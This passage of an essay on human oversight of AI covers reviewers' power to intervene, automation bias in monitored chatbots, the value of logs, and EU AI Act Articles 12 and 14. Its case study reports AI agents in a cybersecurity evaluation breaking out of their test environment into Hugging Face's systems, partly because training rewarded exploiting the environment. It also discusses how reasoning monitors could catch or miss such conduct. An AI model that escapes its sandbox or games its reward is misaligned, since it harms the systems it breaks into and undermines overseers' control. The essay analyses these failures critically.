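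Planted cases cover only the harms that somebody has imagined. Other harms are probably missing from the classifier's training too, so complaints and outside investigations remain important. With these checks, and the authority to change the threshold or withdraw the product, people can delegate the reading to a machine without giving up oversight, but if they only work through the queue, they oversee only what the machine selects.

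### The power to intervene

The fifth premise is in one respect easier to satisfy in software than in most industries, because a company that runs its own chatbot can withdraw a dangerous feature from every user at once, without a physical recall.

However, the people who read logs rarely have that power. A reviewer may be able to ban an account but not retrain the model, and her recommendation may go to someone with other priorities, as plaintiffs allege happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured feelings, not conduct at work, but it suggests that reviewers who are given a duty without real options may stop seeing the outcome as their responsibility.

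Making reviewers answer for their decisions can also discourage them from intervening. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make people more attentive, but they warn that an overseer who must file a report each time she overrides the system may leave a bad output alone if she thinks she couldn't justify the change. An operator could reduce this bias by requiring a reason for dismissing a flag as well as for acting on one.

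Green worries that blame will fall on the least powerful person. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use or supply the system.

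A governor's log could encourage the same response. It would record which reviewer dismissed a flag, but probably not the meeting in which executives halved the review team. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for one risk, so the reviewer could answer for her decision and the executives for the conditions in which she made it. That only works if the company records changes to thresholds, staffing and policy as carefully as it records conversations.

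### Trust in a product that is said to be monitored

Even a governor that works can leave a user less safe if other people stop paying attention. Suppose a father who asks his daughter about her chats would notice half of all dangerous developments. The app then adds alerts that catch 40%. If he stays as attentive, and the alerts and his questions miss different things at random, together they catch:

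1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 70%

If he stops asking because the app is "monitored", the alerts catch only 40% of the dangers, fewer than he caught alone. To match his earlier rate, he would still have to notice about 17% of the dangers himself.

Attention is likely to fall over time. Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", which can develop when someone relies on a machine for a long time and nothing goes wrong. Dangerous conversations are rare, so a parent will receive no alerts in most weeks whether or not the governor works. Each quiet week can make him more confident, even though it provides little evidence that the governor works.

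A log of thoughts may increase trust further. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong or the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. A fluent reasoning trace could have the same effect on a parent or an investigator.

Oversight can also reassure the people who approve a product. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court required a list of warnings about the tool and relied on judges to use their discretion. Green argues that these safeguards eased the court's concerns without making the scores more accurate. Similarly, an executive who would hesitate to offer teenagers a romantic companion might agree after hearing that a governor reviews every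 reply.

This objection applies Green's evidence to parents and chatbots by inference, since that evidence comes mainly from officials and experimental subjects who worked with predictions. Some extra trust is also justified, because a governor that catches 40% of dangers does reduce the risk. It becomes a problem when people trust the governor as if it caught nearly all of them.

The obvious remedy is to tell parents how often the alerts fail. "Our alerts miss about six in ten dangerous conversations" would reassure far fewer parents than "every reply is reviewed". Telling them may not be enough, since Green reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. The product could also keep parents involved, for example by suggesting a monthly conversation with the child even if nothing has been flagged. A test alert after set-up would show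 whether the connection worked. The objection is therefore a reason to avoid vague reassurance and poor design, but not to remove a governor that catches real harm.

### What logging alone is worth

A log can be worth keeping even if nobody reads it routinely. The first benefit is deterrence. A reviewer who knows her name will stay beside a dismissed flag has a reason to read the conversation, and an engineer has a reason not to quietly lower a safeguard before a product launch. This works only if they believe someone may open the log later. The prospect of later scrutiny may also lead a company that expects lawsuits to record less, which is an argument for a legal duty to keep logs.

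A log also lets investigators reconstruct what happened. Memories fade, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, so without a record investigators may never find the fault. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this reason, and although nobody reads them during the flight, they benefit later passengers.

In court, an intact log can settle a dispute that would otherwise depend on each side's word, such as whether OpenAI had stored the flags alleged in the Raine case.

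These benefits justify logging even when the other premises fail, but they mostly come after the harm. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, a log gives overseers some epistemic access, often too late, and no causal power.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said that a research model it did not intend to release was behind the activity, and that it had meant agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and testing.

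Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the safeguards in the company's products "would have detected" the incident as unsafe. These claims seem to be a strong argument for monitoring everything.

But OpenAI had received warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reach the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Measured against the five premises, the incident looks like this:

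| Premise | What happened |
|---|---|
| The governor covers all activity | The reasoning monitor wasn't running |
| The log shows what moved the AI | OpenAI thinks the agents' reasoning would probably have revealed the danger |
| The log is complete and unaltered | Enough records survived for a later investigation, which doesn't prove that they were complete |
| Someone competent and independent reads it | OpenAI's own staff saw some signs, and outsiders investigated afterwards |
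| That person can intervene and answers for not doing so | The June alert did not stop the evaluation |

The first row supports OpenAI's explanation, but the last shows why it is incomplete. A reasoning monitor would have sent another warning to a company that had already failed to act on earlier ones. That warning might have worked if it had been clearer and more urgent. But an alert can fail because nobody understands it, its recipient lacks authority, or someone decides to continue anyway, and a better monitor mainly addresses the first problem. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since its plan includes a more centralised process for responding to incidents as well as more monitoring of reasoning.

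Recognising the danger in a record afterwards is also different from finding it at the time. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that detecting a problem in one agent's record isn't the same as raising a usable alarm across millions of records, where even a low false positive rate can produce thousands of false alarms. This is a serious objection, but Küsters also describes a collective of agents that shared their methods. Many related flags at about the same time would have stood out more than a single one, so OpenAI's claim remains plausible, though it is still the company's judgement about what its own tool would have done.

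The incident also illustrates the tracking condition. The Next Web reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. To that extent, the agents were responding to the reward rather than to what OpenAI wanted, much as the image classifier responded to snow.

The logs did not prevent the attack, but they helped explain it afterwards. METR, a non-profit evaluator, independently investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, which would have been impossible without records. This is only indirect evidence about consumer products, because the agents were part of internal research. But OpenAI's account implies that this part of its research lacked safeguards that its products have, so a company that says it "uses" a monitor needs to specify where.

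### Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act

European law treats recording and human oversight as separate duties. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Yue Zhao and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about a system. A maker could log many events and still be unable to show that a person had reviewed every serious flag.

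Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, the overseer must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
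- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The last two duties concern causal power, and most of the others concern knowledge. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to ensure that its overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law therefore includes much of what the fourth and fifth premises require, which the specimen claim leaves out.

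Sterz and colleagues find gaps in Article 14. It mentions the system's output but not its input, and it doesn't directly require overseers to have fitting intentions. It requires that overseers be kept aware of automation bias, but Green's evidence indicates that awareness won't remove the problem. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves courts and standards bodies to decide what counts as effective in each case.

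Both articles cover only high-risk systems. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as some hiring and education systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. A chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because people confide in it, so many companion apps will probably fall outside both articles. Testing before release can also fall outside the Act. Article 2(8) exempts systems that are not yet on the market, which is why Küsters thinks the Hugging Face incident is probably exempt from the Act's reporting rules.
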